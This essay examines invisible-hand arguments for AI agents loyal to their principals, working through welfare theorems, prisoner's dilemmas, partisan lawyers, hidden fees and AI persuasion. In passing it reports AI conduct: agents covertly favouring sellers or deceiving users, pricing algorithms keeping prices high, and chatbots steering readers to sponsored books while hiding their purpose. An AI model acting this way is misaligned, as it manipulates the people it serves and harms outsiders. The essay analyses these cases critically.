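# Invisible-hand arguments for loyal AI agents, and the market failures that defeat them

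## Loyal agents, impartial justification and the idea of an invisible hand

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone, such as searching, writing, buying, booking and negotiating. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Several legal and technical writers want such agents to be loyal, which means roughly that they work only for the principal. This isn't obviously defensible once other people's interests count too. One defence, the invisible-hand argument, is that if everybody has a loyal agent, competition and bargaining among the agents produce a result that is good for all, although no agent aims at it.

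Suppose Ana and Ben apply for the same job. Ana's agent studies the employer's past advertisements, rewrites her CV to match them, rehearses the interview with her and finds a former colleague who will recommend her. Ben's agent does the same for him. Neither agent lies or breaks a law, but there is only one job, so whatever Ana's agent adds to her chance of getting it reduces Ben's. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) describes the same pattern in software that polishes résumés, competes for scarce educational places or snaps up event tickets, which gives its user an advantage and may put rivals at a disadvantage. Someone who cares about Ana and Ben equally might need persuading that Ana's agent is a good thing, even though Ana would not.

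### What a loyal agent is

A loyal agent advances its principal's interests within the law and gives no independent weight to the interests of others. If Ana wants Ben to do well, her agent takes that into account because she wants it. If she doesn't care, Ben's interests make no difference to what her agent does, except where the law protects him.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws nearly the same definition from the law of agency, arguing that developers should train an agent to be loyal to its principal except where loyalty would mean breaking the law. An earlier proposal, *AI loyalty* (2020), calls for assistants that explicitly put the user's interests first, but it is slightly less strict about legality. If the user wants to speed, the assistant might point out that speeding is illegal and let the user take responsibility. Under the stricter definition, the principal cannot waive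 the legal limit.

Many existing products are not loyal in this sense. *AI Agents and the Law* describes a shopping agent that passes over a lower price because its hidden instructions favour certain sellers. That agent works partly for the company that deployed it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents may use confidential information for marketing or to train new models, and can deceive the people they serve. Human agents owe their principals a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for the principal's benefit, but *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that this duty does not currently extend to conversational AI.

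So the perfectly loyal agent is partly an ideal. It is still the right thing to examine, because disloyalty and harm to outsiders are separate problems. Even if a company removed every seller preference and data leak, Ana's agent would still lower Ben's chance of getting the job. *AI loyalty* makes a good case that users who trust an assistant will tell it more, which will help it serve them better, but this benefit to Ana has no bearing on what happens to Ben.

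### Direct and indirect justification

An impartial standard gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, the philosopher Goodin (1988) treats impartiality as common ground between utilitarians and Kantians, who agree on little else. He also notes that impartial principles can permit or even require unequal treatment in particular cases. Impartiality rules out favouritism only in the basic principles themselves.

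Loyalty can be justified directly by claiming that the principal matters more, at least to the agent. On this view, my user comes first because she is my user. Ordinary morality contains many such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* lists duties to friends, family, colleagues, fellow citizens and people to whom one has made a promise, and contrasts them with duties owed to everyone. Impartialists have long been suspicious of claims like these. In an example from William Godwin, retold by Goodin, a house is on fire and there is time to save either a great public benefactor or one's own mother. Godwin chose the benefactor, which few readers have been able to do as calmly, and asked what magic there was in the word "my".

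This reaction may give little support to loyal AI agents, though, because Ana's tie to her agent is a commercial service and not a family bond. The company that sells the agent may have promised her loyal service, which looks like a better basis for loyalty. But we would still need to ask whether companies should make such promises to everyone, and an impartial person will want to know what happens when they do.

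An indirect justification grants that Ana and Ben matter equally, and claims that everyone fares better if each agent serves its own user. Goodin explains special duties this way. He sees them as shares of the general duties that everyone has towards everyone, which a community assigns to particular people because the work then gets done better. Patients, for example, do better with their own doctor than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. Goodin adds that a system in which each advocate argues only for its own side works only if everyone has an advocate. The same condition applies to AI agents. If Ben can't afford an agent, nobody can defend Ana's as part of a scheme that looks after them both.

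If loyal agents make people worse off on the whole, the indirect justification for loyalty fails, because it is a claim about consequences. Someone could still believe that the principal matters more. The indirect justification may also turn out to be true of shopping but false of hiring.

### Smith's merchant and Nozick's definition

The model for this kind of indirect justification comes from Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). In a chapter against restrictions on imports, Smith considers a merchant deciding where to put his capital. If profits are about equal, the merchant prefers trade at home to trade abroad, because he can keep his goods in view, knows better whom to trust and knows the law if somebody cheats him. He also invests in the industry whose produce will be worth most, because his own profit rises with that value. Smith equates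 a society's annual revenue with the exchangeable value of everything its industry produces in the year, so merchants who each seek the most valuable produce together raise that revenue as far as they can. Each intends only his own gain and is "led by an invisible hand to promote an end" he did not intend.

Smith's claim is more modest than the phrase's reputation suggests. He writes only that the merchant "frequently" serves society better by pursuing his own interest than by trying to serve society. He measures success by total revenue, regardless of who receives it. He also used the phrase for things other than markets. Wight, a scholar of Smith's thought, counts three uses that at first seem to have little in common: superstition in early belief systems, the way income trickles down, and the merchant.

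In the same passage, Smith says he thinks each individual, in his local situation, can judge much better than any statesman where his capital will do best. This remark supports the case for loyal agents better than the famous phrase does, because something similar is plausible for software. Ana's agent has her correspondence, calendar and instructions, but almost no information about Ben. If it tried to serve both of them, it would have to guess about Ben, whereas two loyal agents would each have good information.

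In Smith's story, private gain benefits the public because the merchant has to offer something other people will pay for. The essay *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the textbook example of a baker who earns more by baking tastier or cheaper bread and so feeds the neighbourhood well. Ana's agent, by contrast, can succeed without offering Ben anything.

In all these cases, a good result comes about that no participant intends. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, does not require the result to be good. He defines an invisible-hand explanation as one that shows how a pattern that looks designed can arise or persist through the actions of people who did not have it in mind. He describes two mechanisms. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever does not fit the pattern. In an equilibrium process, each participant adjusts to local conditions, which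 changes the conditions for those nearby, until the adjustments add up to a pattern. His examples include Carl Menger's account of how money arose and Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Segregation is hardly a public benefit, and Nozick says that the notion is descriptive, not normative. Some things that could arise by an invisible hand might better arise through deliberate intervention.

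An invisible-hand argument for loyal agents therefore has two parts: an explanation of how the separate efforts of many loyal agents produce some overall result, and a judgement that this result is good. The judgement would still need defending even if the explanation were fully established.

Nozick also raises a puzzle about institutions that people set up because they expect self-interested behaviour inside them to produce a certain pattern, which the designers can see even though the participants can't. AI companies would be in the designers' position if they built loyal agents because they accepted the invisible-hand argument. Ana's agent would not be aiming at the common good, but the companies would be, so they would have reason to change the design wherever it failed to serve that good.

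### Efficient outcomes and good ones

"Good for all" can mean more than one thing. Economists most often start from Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Another meaning is aggregate welfare, the sum of everyone's well-being, which depends on who gets what as well as on whether anything is wasted.

If Ana and Ben have 100 pounds to divide and Ana takes all of it, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because the only way to give Ben a pound is to take one from her. An even split is efficient too. If each gets 40 and the remaining 20 go to waste, the outcome is inefficient, because either could have had the 20 without the other losing anything.

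Suppose, for illustration, that a person's well-being is the square root of their money, so an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. The even split then gives Ana and Ben about 7.1 each, or 14.1 in total. If Ana takes everything, the total is 10. The wasteful outcome gives them about 6.3 each, or 12.6 in total, which is more than the efficient outcome where Ben gets nothing. Efficiency is worth having, but someone with an impartial standard might reasonably prefer an inefficient outcome to an efficient one.

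This matters for the invisible-hand argument because its main formal support, the first welfare theorem, concerns only Pareto efficiency. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the resulting bias. Perfect markets maximise a weighted form of social welfare, in which people who own little at the start get a low weight. An impartial standard gives Ben the same weight as Ana, whatever he starts with.

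### The prisoner's dilemma

Loyal agents can also fail to deliver efficiency. Suppose the job is worth 1,000 to whichever applicant gets it, and using an agent costs 200. Ana and Ben are equally strong candidates. If neither uses an agent, each has an even chance and expects 500. If both do, their chances are still even, but each pays 200 and so expects 300. If only one uses an agent, that applicant has a nine-in-ten chance and expects 900 minus the 200 cost, or 700. The other has a one-in-ten chance and expects 100.

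| | Ben uses no agent | Ben uses an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana uses no agent** | Ana 500, Ben 500 | Ana 100, Ben 700 |
| **Ana uses an agent** | Ana 700, Ben 100 | Ana 300, Ben 300 |

If Ben has no agent, Ana gets 700 with one and 500 without. If Ben has an agent, she gets 300 with one and 100 without. She therefore does better with an agent whatever Ben does, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. So both use agents and get 300 each, when they could have had 500 each without them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, but all do worse if they all make it than if none of them do.

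According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences. The idea may be older. The encyclopedia quotes the game theorist Howard Raiffa, who thought economists had probably known for a long time that choices that are best for each party can together be Pareto inefficient.

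The outcome with two agents is the only one of the four in the table that is Pareto inefficient, since both applicants prefer the outcome with no agents. Whatever Ben does, using an agent gains Ana 200 and costs Ben 400. A loyal agent considers only Ana's gain, but an impartial standard also counts Ben's loss. By that standard each agent is a net loss of 200, which is what it costs to run, because it only moves the job from one person to another. The combined expectation falls from 1,000 with no agents to 800 with one and 600 with two.

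The agents in this story aren't selfish, since each works entirely for somebody else. But Parfit (1984) showed in *Reasons and Persons* that such agents can still make things worse for the people they serve. He imagined two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Whatever the other parent does, each does better for their own child by saving it, but if both do this, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit then replaced the two prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma with their lawyers and called the result the Prisoner's Lawyer's Dilemma. If both lawyers give priority to their own clients, both clients do worse than if neither lawyer had. Parfit thought the problem came from giving priority, whether to oneself or to others.

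Parfit's general conditions for such cases can be applied to AI agents. First, a rule must give different agents different aims, which "serve your own principal" does by definition. Second, how well each aim is achieved must depend partly on what the other agents do, as it does whenever two people want the same job. Third, one agent's choice must not influence another's. This condition is the least likely to hold for AI agents, since they might be able to communicate, make commitments or read one another's instructions.

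The dilemma can return when people choose their agents' goals. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) sketches a game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over a surplus. Each person may want an agent that bargains harder than they would themselves, and the paper describes the risk of a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus.

This does not mean that loyalty always ends in a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the dilemma in which two people would both gain by exchanging caps, and concludes that any market for mutually beneficial exchange must overcome or avoid the dilemma. A shop overcomes it by handing over the goods only when the customer pays. Ana and Ben have nothing to exchange and no similar way to overcome the dilemma.

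The example also rests on assumptions that a real case might not meet. It leaves out the employer, who would gain something if the agents' work made it easier to see which candidate was better. It fixes the cost of an agent at 200, whereas economists' models of contests let each side choose how much to spend. It also assumes that Ana cares only about her own expected payoff. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who pick an AI to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, including some who want to cooperate if they think the other side is likely enough to do so. If Ana is like them, a loyal agent would stand down on her instructions, but she would still need some reason to believe that Ben's agent would do the same.

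## The argument and the conditions of the first welfare theorem

The invisible-hand argument for loyal agents has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Everyone whose interests are at stake has an agent, or somebody else, to represent them.
2. Each agent pursues its principal's interests competently.
3. The agents interact under conditions that turn these separate pursuits into a Pareto efficient result.
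4. A Pareto efficient result is good by the impartial standard.
5. Therefore each agent's loyalty to its own principal is justified.

Pointing out that Ben can't afford an agent is an objection to the premise about representation. Cost may be less of an obstacle than it is with human representatives, because software is cheap to copy. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on AI agents in digital markets, suggests that providers may give some agents away and fund them through advertising. But an agent that depends on advertisers may not be loyal to Ben, so he could have an agent that doesn't represent him.

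The premise about competence fails if agents misread what people want. *An Economy of AI Agents* reports a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an infinite population, but they represent their humans imperfectly. When many characteristics matter, even small errors make the matches so poor that people would do better to meet just two others in person. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, objects that researchers tend to compare agents with a nearly omniscient ideal rather than with the people they would replace, who often have only a vague idea of what they want. That objection seems right if the question is whether Ana should use an agent. But the theorem behind the invisible-hand argument assumes that people get the best they can afford, and an agent could easily outperform a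 tired shopper and still fall short of that standard.

Most objections, including the prisoner's dilemma in hiring, harmful side effects and hidden information, concern the conditions in premise 3. People who care about who gets what will object to premise 4 instead. One can also accept all four premises and reject the conclusion. Vermeule (2010), in *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, notes that even if an invisible-hand justification is sound, another arrangement might produce the same benefit with fewer drawbacks.

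Vermeule, a legal scholar, also explains why premise 3 matters so much. In his view, an invisible-hand argument must explain how a pattern arises, name a benefit, and identify a mechanism that connects the two. He thinks James Madison's defence of the separation of powers lacks this mechanism, since nothing in the bargaining between president, legislature and courts aligns their private gains with the public's. In markets, the price system is the mechanism, and the first welfare theorem describes what it can do.

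### The theorem and its proof

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices, purchases and sales at which consumers choose the best they can afford, firms make as much profit as they can, and supply equals demand for every good. The first welfare theorem is that, under certain conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

Suppose Ana starts with eight loaves of bread and Ben with eight bottles of milk. Each ranks bundles by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of bottles, so both like a mixture. If a loaf and a bottle cost a pound each, Ana and Ben each have eight pounds to spend and do best with four of each. Ana sells four loaves and buys four bottles, Ben does the reverse, and nothing is left over. Ben can't do better without making Ana worse off, because any bundle that leaves her no worse off costs at least eight pounds. The bread and milk are worth sixteen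 pounds in total, so at most eight pounds' worth would remain for Ben, and he already has the best bundle that eight pounds can buy.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) sets out the general proof in full, and it follows the same reasoning. Let *p* be the equilibrium prices and *x*ᵢ what person *i* consumes in equilibrium, so that *p·x*ᵢ is the cost of that consumption. Suppose some other feasible allocation, *x′*, would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

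- Anyone who is better off under *x′* has a bundle that costs more than their equilibrium bundle, so *p·x′*ᵢ > *p·x*ᵢ. Otherwise they would have bought it.
- Everyone else has a bundle that costs at least as much as before, so *p·x′*ᵢ ≥ *p·x*ᵢ. If it cost less, they could have spent the difference and ended up better off than they are in equilibrium.
- Adding these up gives Σ *p·x′*ᵢ > Σ *p·x*ᵢ. But firms already make the most profit they can at these prices, so nothing that the economy could produce is worth more in total than what it does produce. The allocation *x′* is therefore impossible.

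The proof does not require anyone to care about anyone else, which is why the theorem appeals to defenders of loyal agents. But the proof starts from an equilibrium and does not show that trade will reach one.

### Four conditions

The theorem requires buyers and sellers to take prices as given, which they do when each is too small to affect them. An agent that orders one phone charger from a marketplace with thousands of buyers and sellers meets this condition. Sellers' pricing agents may not meet it. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cites similar evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Each algorithm could have been perfectly loyal to its own station. One-to-one haggling also breaks the condition, because the price then depends on what the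 two agents say to each other. An invisible-hand argument that relies on bargaining therefore needs support other than this theorem.

Markets must also be complete, which means that everything people care about has a price, including delivery on a particular date or a payment if a particular event happens. The market for flights comes close, since Ana's agent can pay separately for a window seat, an extra bag and the right to cancel. But if she wants insurance against her skills losing their value in ten years' time, her agent will probably find nobody who sells it. The proof shows only that people have the best of what is on sale. Agents may fill some of the gaps. Shahidi and colleagues expect that cheaper checks on identity and reputation will allow negotiations over purchases that used to be too small to justify them.

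The theorem requires that there be no technological externalities, which are effects on others' well-being or production that do not work through prices. If Ana's agent buys her a sandwich, the price covers the shop's costs and the purchase need not affect anyone else. But if the agent checks a small website every few seconds for a cheaper sandwich, the website's owner pays for the extra traffic. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, now lets owners charge agents for visits, which Shahidi and colleagues describe as making market participants pay for the costs they impose on others. If the charge matched the cost, the agent's visits would meet the condition.

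Finally, consumers must always want more of something, so that whatever they have, some slightly different bundle would suit them better. Most shoppers meet this condition, because money their agent saves on a hotel can go towards dinner. But suppose Ben wants nothing beyond the items on his list. Once his agent has bought them, it has no reason to sell his leftover store credit and might let it expire. Ana could have used the credit without making Ben worse off, so the outcome is inefficient. The same waste occurs if Ben wants more but his agent treats the list as complete.

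When one of these conditions fails, the proof no longer holds, but the outcome could still be efficient. A critic of loyal agents therefore has to show that the failure causes harm.

### What people need to know

Information is not one of the four conditions, and part of the theorem's appeal is how little anyone needs to know about other people. Ana can respond to a rise in the price of milk without knowing whether the cows are ill or Ben has started baking. Friedrich Hayek based a separate defence of markets on this point. As Vermeule summarises it, the market uses knowledge that is scattered across society, and so coordinates people's plans better than a central planner could. Hayek's argument, like Smith's remark about local judgement, supports loyal agents.

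People do need to know what they are buying, though. Uncertainty that everyone shares is harmless in principle, because complete markets would include a contract for every possibility. If neither Ana nor the organiser of an outdoor concert knows whether it will rain, she can buy a ticket that pays her back if it does. Uncertainty becomes a problem when one side knows more than the other. If a seller knows that a handbag is fake and Ana's agent can't tell, fake and authentic bags will sell at the same price, even though Ana cares about the difference. The hidden information then has the same effect as a missing market, because two different goods need two prices. The condition is met if Ana's agent can verify the maker's certificate. Perrier describes how this condition could fail if AI-generated attestations could make fraudulent goods look authentic.

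Hidden differences can do far more damage in theory. *An Economy of AI Agents* reports a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines multiply faster than others, and market participants cannot perfectly tell them apart. In every stable equilibrium, the faster-multiplying machines take over, the economy produces only more machines, and people consume nothing. The result is about production, and the machines are hardly loyal agents, but it shows how completely the first welfare theorem can fail when buyers don't know what they have bought.

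### Distribution and the second welfare theorem

Even if every condition holds, the result depends on what people start with. Suppose Ana starts with seven loaves and seven bottles, and Ben with one of each. If loaves and bottles each cost a pound, both already have the best bundle they can afford, so nobody trades and the outcome is efficient. Even the best agent could not find Ben a better deal.

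Giving each person four loaves and four bottles would also be efficient. Efficiency gives no reason to choose between the two outcomes, but the equal one has higher aggregate welfare if, as in the earlier example, an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many.

The second welfare theorem states that any Pareto efficient outcome can be a competitive equilibrium if somebody first redistributes what people start with. It needs extra conditions, chiefly that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that production has no economies of scale. In the example, a government could take three loaves and three bottles from Ana, give them to Ben and leave the rest to the market.

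This suggests a division of labour in which loyal agents look after efficiency and the government looks after distribution. Premise 4 would be much easier to defend if the redistribution took place, but the theorem shows only that it is possible. The transfers also have to be lump sums, so that people cannot change the amount by behaving differently. Governments mostly tax income and spending, so people can pay less by earning or buying less, and some efficiency is usually lost. Loyal agents might make redistribution even harder, since Ana's agent would look for every lawful way to reduce her tax bill.

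### What economists expect of AI agents

Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents*, use the two welfare theorems as their benchmark. They expect agents to reduce the cost of trading by researching products and checking prices. In the September 2025 version, they write that this "pushes us toward the Arrow-Debreu world", meaning Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's model of complete, competitive markets. The December version drops the phrase but keeps the prediction about trading costs.

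Hadfield and Koh worry that agents will sometimes buy the wrong things because nobody can specify a person's preferences completely. The person then gets a worse bundle at the going prices, much as if they had made the mistake themselves. Prices may also stop reflecting what people want, which could harm people whose own agents made no mistakes. Hadfield and Koh say that this second problem does not occur if markets are large, so that each consumer has little effect on the price, and if agents' errors are independent and average out to zero.

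Suppose 10,000 agents buy olive oil and each is equally likely to buy a litre too much or a litre too little. If their errors are independent, total demand will typically be off by about 100 litres, the square root of 10,000, and the price will hardly move. If they all make the same error, demand will be off by 10,000 litres. Independence looks doubtful when many agents run on the same few models. Hadfield and Koh mention that it can also fail when agents have a systematic bias towards certain marketplaces or when third parties manipulate agents' choices.

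Agents' errors can also help consumers. In a model by Dai and Koh, the gap between what people want and what their agents choose lowers prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes. A more accurate agent therefore may not always make for a better market, although this is a theoretical possibility that may be rare in practice.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make searching easier, to resist advertising that carries no information and to reward firms for making what people want. But they warn that "the equilibrium outcomes may be suboptimal" even if adopting an agent is rational for each person and firm. They give three reasons: externalities between agents, agents that imperfectly follow their principals' wishes, and information that only one side has. Only the second is a failure of loyalty or competence, so the other two could remain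 even if every agent served its principal perfectly.

They also treat the size of the gains and their division as separate questions. If agents tell sellers what their users want, sellers can offer more suitable products, but they can also charge each user as much as that user will pay. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to end price differences by making shops easy to compare, and that it largely didn't. Agents might even widen the differences by matching people more closely to distinctive products. Rothschild adds that large platforms will keep a disproportionate share of the benefit if they prevent agents from communicating freely with outsiders. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, which seems fair given how few markets have adopted agents so far.

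### A theorem for economies with autonomous agents

In a preprint, Perrier restates the first welfare theorem for economies in which artificial systems make some of the choices. The restatement keeps the familiar requirements and adds several that could previously be taken for granted. Whose welfare counts must be settled before trade begins. Goods must have prices that reflect their quality, their origin and who is liable for them. An agent's objective must match its principal's welfare, or a penalty on the difference must correct its choices. No one may manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it.

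Perrier also gives an upper limit on the loss an imperfect agent can cause its principal when it chooses within a fixed budget at fixed prices. If the agent's valuation of every affordable option is within some distance of the principal's own, the principal loses at most twice that distance. Suppose Ana's agent is never wrong by more than five pounds. It might value a coat worth 100 pounds to her at 95, and one worth 91 to her at 96. It would then buy the worse coat and she would lose nine pounds of value, but she could never lose more than ten. This limit covers only Ana's own loss, not the effect on prices when many agents err together.

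The restated theorem offers limited reassurance. Its proof is the standard one, and it works because the added conditions rule out the new problems. Perrier presents the theorem partly as a way to find what needs repair, by checking which conditions fail. Loyalty alone does little to ensure that the conditions hold. A perfectly loyal agent meets the requirement to match its principal's welfare, but it may be more likely than a less loyal agent to break the rule against manipulation, since changing Ben's beliefs will sometimes be the best way to serve Ana.

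### The same defence of partisan lawyers

Lawyers have relied on an argument of this form for much longer. Each advocate argues only for the client, and the contest is supposed to bring out the truth better than an impartial inquiry would. Vermeule quotes the Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen, who thought that a trial should be a public inquiry into the truth, and that the best way to conduct one was probably to let each side say all it could for itself.

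The philosopher David Luban calls this the adversary system excuse. His essay of that name (Luban, 2007) opens with Samuel Taylor Coleridge's remark that an advocate has no right to do for a client what the client could not in good conscience do for himself. In a 1983 version, Luban pointed out that we can't check directly whether trials find the truth, because we seldom learn the facts in any other way. He doubted that the tricks of opposing advocates cancel out, since they could just as well leave the jury more confused. He also doubted that courts in which judges lead the inquiry are much more or less accurate, because after so many centuries everybody would know of any large difference. That leaves the pragmatic justification that the adversary system does about as well as the alternatives, which Luban thinks is too weak to excuse serious wrongs.

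Vermeule replies that every invisible-hand process looks astonishing to someone who examines only its inputs. Self-interested traders don't look like a promising source of public benefit either. This is logically fair, but it supports markets more than trials, because the welfare theorem's reason for expecting good results from self-interested trade depends on prices, which trials lack. Vermeule concludes that invisible-hand justifications are most plausible where something works like a price system. By that test, the case for Ana's shopping agent is stronger than the case for her lawyer. The case for her job-application agent is weaker than both, since no price balances her efforts against Ben's, and the employer judges between them without rules of evidence or a right of reply.

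Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, distinguishes three versions of the argument. The strongest is that things go better if everyone serves a narrow aim than if everyone tries to consider everything. A conditional version is that if some people are partisan, it is best that all are, though it might be better still if none were. The weakest is that institutions can neutralise the harm partisans do. A defender of loyal agents needs the strongest version. The conditional one would give Ana a good reason to get an agent once Ben has one, but she would have the same reason in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would prefer a world without agents.

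Applbaum imagines a country called Badland, where everybody pursues their own advantage by manipulation and deceit. In neighbouring Roland, people have the same desires, but each appoints a trustee to pursue those desires and serves as trustee for somebody else. The same people suffer the same harms as in Badland, yet the citizens of Roland pride themselves on their virtue, because they are only doing their duty to their clients. A society in which everyone has a loyal AI agent could look much like Roland. A company's promise to serve Ana loyally would not justify wronging others for her, because Applbaum denies that a promise to wrong someone has any moral force.

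His objection to the argument's final step is that a good system does not automatically justify what each participant does within it. Public debate may benefit from a variety of opinions, but that gives nobody a reason to adopt a false one. The objection applies somewhat differently to software, since an AI company can consider the whole system when choosing its agents' general behaviour. But the company could also choose agents that are loyal except when loyalty requires deceiving people. The invisible-hand argument would have to show that these agents produce worse results overall than fully loyal ones, and the welfare theorem gives no reason to think so.

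The theorem may even depend on some restraint. Vermeule quotes Applbaum, who writes that good results in equilibrium require "at least some voluntary compliance with nonlegal prescriptions". Good faith between traders is an example, because no contract can rule out every trick. A loyal agent would show more good faith than the law requires only when its principal wanted it to or stood to gain.

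## Sellers who exploit consumer mistakes, and agents that protect buyers

The proof of the first welfare theorem assumes that people buy the best bundle they can afford. Often they don't, and some sellers earn much of their profit from these mistakes. The invisible-hand argument for loyal agents looks strongest in such markets, because an agent that corrects its principal's mistakes also brings the market closer to what the theorem assumes. At first sight, the only loss is the profit that sellers made from the mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that these markets may be the best case for agents.

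### Contracts that profit from misjudged use

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied attendance at three American health clubs. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 a visit, though a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. The most likely explanation is that people overestimate their future willpower. Someone who expects to go eight times a month will think a $70 membership costs less than $9 a visit. A club that understands this mistake can charge a high flat fee and nothing per visit.

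*Selling to Overconfident Consumers* (Grubb, 2009) attributes the usual structure of mobile-phone plans to a different mistake. Customers may be right about their average use but underestimate how much it varies. Suppose Ben expects to talk for 300 minutes every month, but he actually talks for 100 minutes in half the months and 500 in the other half. One company offers unlimited calls for 40 pounds a month. Another charges 30 pounds for 400 minutes and 40 pence for each extra minute. Ben chooses the second plan because he expects to pay 30 pounds. In the busy months he goes 100 minutes over and pays 70 pounds, so his average bill is 50 pounds.

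The first company can't easily win him back, because he thinks he already has the cheaper plan. Competition pushes phone companies to offer whichever plan looks cheapest to Ben, even if another plan would cost him less.

Part of Ben's loss is only a transfer to the company. Under an impartial standard, the company's gain counts as well as his loss, so an extra 10 pounds on his bill isn't obviously bad in itself. But in a busy month he might also cut short a call worth 20 pence a minute to him that costs the company almost nothing to carry, and nobody gains from that.

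An agent with a year of Ben's bills could quickly work out the true cost of both plans. The gym is a harder case, since Ana may hope that having a membership will make her go. Her agent would have to decide whether to trust her intentions or her past attendance, and either choice could reasonably be called loyal.

### Hidden fees and the people who benefit from them

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains how hidden fees can survive competition. Suppose a hotel room costs 100 pounds to provide, and parking costs the hotel nothing extra. Every hotel charges 40 pounds for parking but doesn't mention it until guests arrive. Half the guests are careless and pay. The other half know about the fee and park elsewhere, an inconvenience equivalent to losing 5 pounds. Hotels compete by cutting the room price until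 they break even at 80 pounds, since the average guest brings in another 20 from parking. A careless guest pays 120 pounds in total, while a careful guest's total cost is only 85, including the inconvenience.

Suppose an honest hotel opens, charging 100 pounds with free parking and advertising the fee that the other hotels hide. Careful guests stay at the other hotels, where their total is only 85 pounds. Careless guests who see the advertisements become careful and do the same. The honest hotel has therefore taught its rivals' customers how to get a better deal without switching, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing". With these numbers, the honest hotel can succeed only if fewer than one guest in eight is careless, because only then is the subsidy to careful guests worth less than the 5 pounds of inconvenience.

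Loyal agents could succeed where the advertisements failed, because they work even if hotels don't profit from educating their guests. Suppose an agent makes a careless guest behave like a careful one. As more guests get agents, prices change as follows.

| Share of guests who are careless | Room price | Cost to a careful guest | Cost to a careless guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 80 | 85 | 120 |
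| A quarter | 90 | 95 | 130 |
| None | 100 | 100 | – |

In the last row, nobody pays the fee, so the honest hotel's offer wins. If Ben was careless and Ana careful, he saves 20 pounds and she loses 15. The 5-pound difference is the inconvenience she no longer has to put up with. The new outcome is efficient, unlike the old one, but Ana is worse off because she had been benefiting from Ben's mistake. By an impartial standard, the change is probably still an improvement. The improvement would be larger if careless guests tend to be poorer than careful ones, and smaller if most careless guests are business travellers who claim the parking on expenses.

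The middle row is more troubling, because giving agents to half of the careless guests raises what the other half pay from 120 pounds to 130. Fewer people now pay the fee, so the room price goes up. The premise that everybody has an agent therefore matters even here, and the people who most need an agent may well be the last to get one.

### What AI adds for sellers

A hotel that could predict which guests would overlook a fee could charge it to them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published initial findings from an inquiry into firms that help retailers set individual prices. These firms had at least 250 clients, and their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned baskets. Confidentiality rules limited the staff to hypothetical examples, so the findings show that the tools exist but not how much more anyone paid. Individual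 prices are a concern when they depend on who won't compare, cancel or notice. A student discount is also an individual price in a loose sense, but it doesn't exploit a mistake.

Sellers can also use AI to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including champion debaters. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. None of the experiments tested selling, and the extra information might even help buyers if it is true.

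Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested something close to selling. They secretly marked a random fifth of a catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book to receive. When a search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot listed them first in neutral language, the figure was only slightly higher, at 26.8%. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, it rose to 61.2%. The effect was similar across five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Adding an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and hardly anyone could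 identify the promoted books.

It's less clear that the persuaded readers were worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, persuaded readers kept their books about as often as the others did. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so there was no reason for them to be worse than the rest. A real sponsor might pay most to promote whatever has the highest profit margin.

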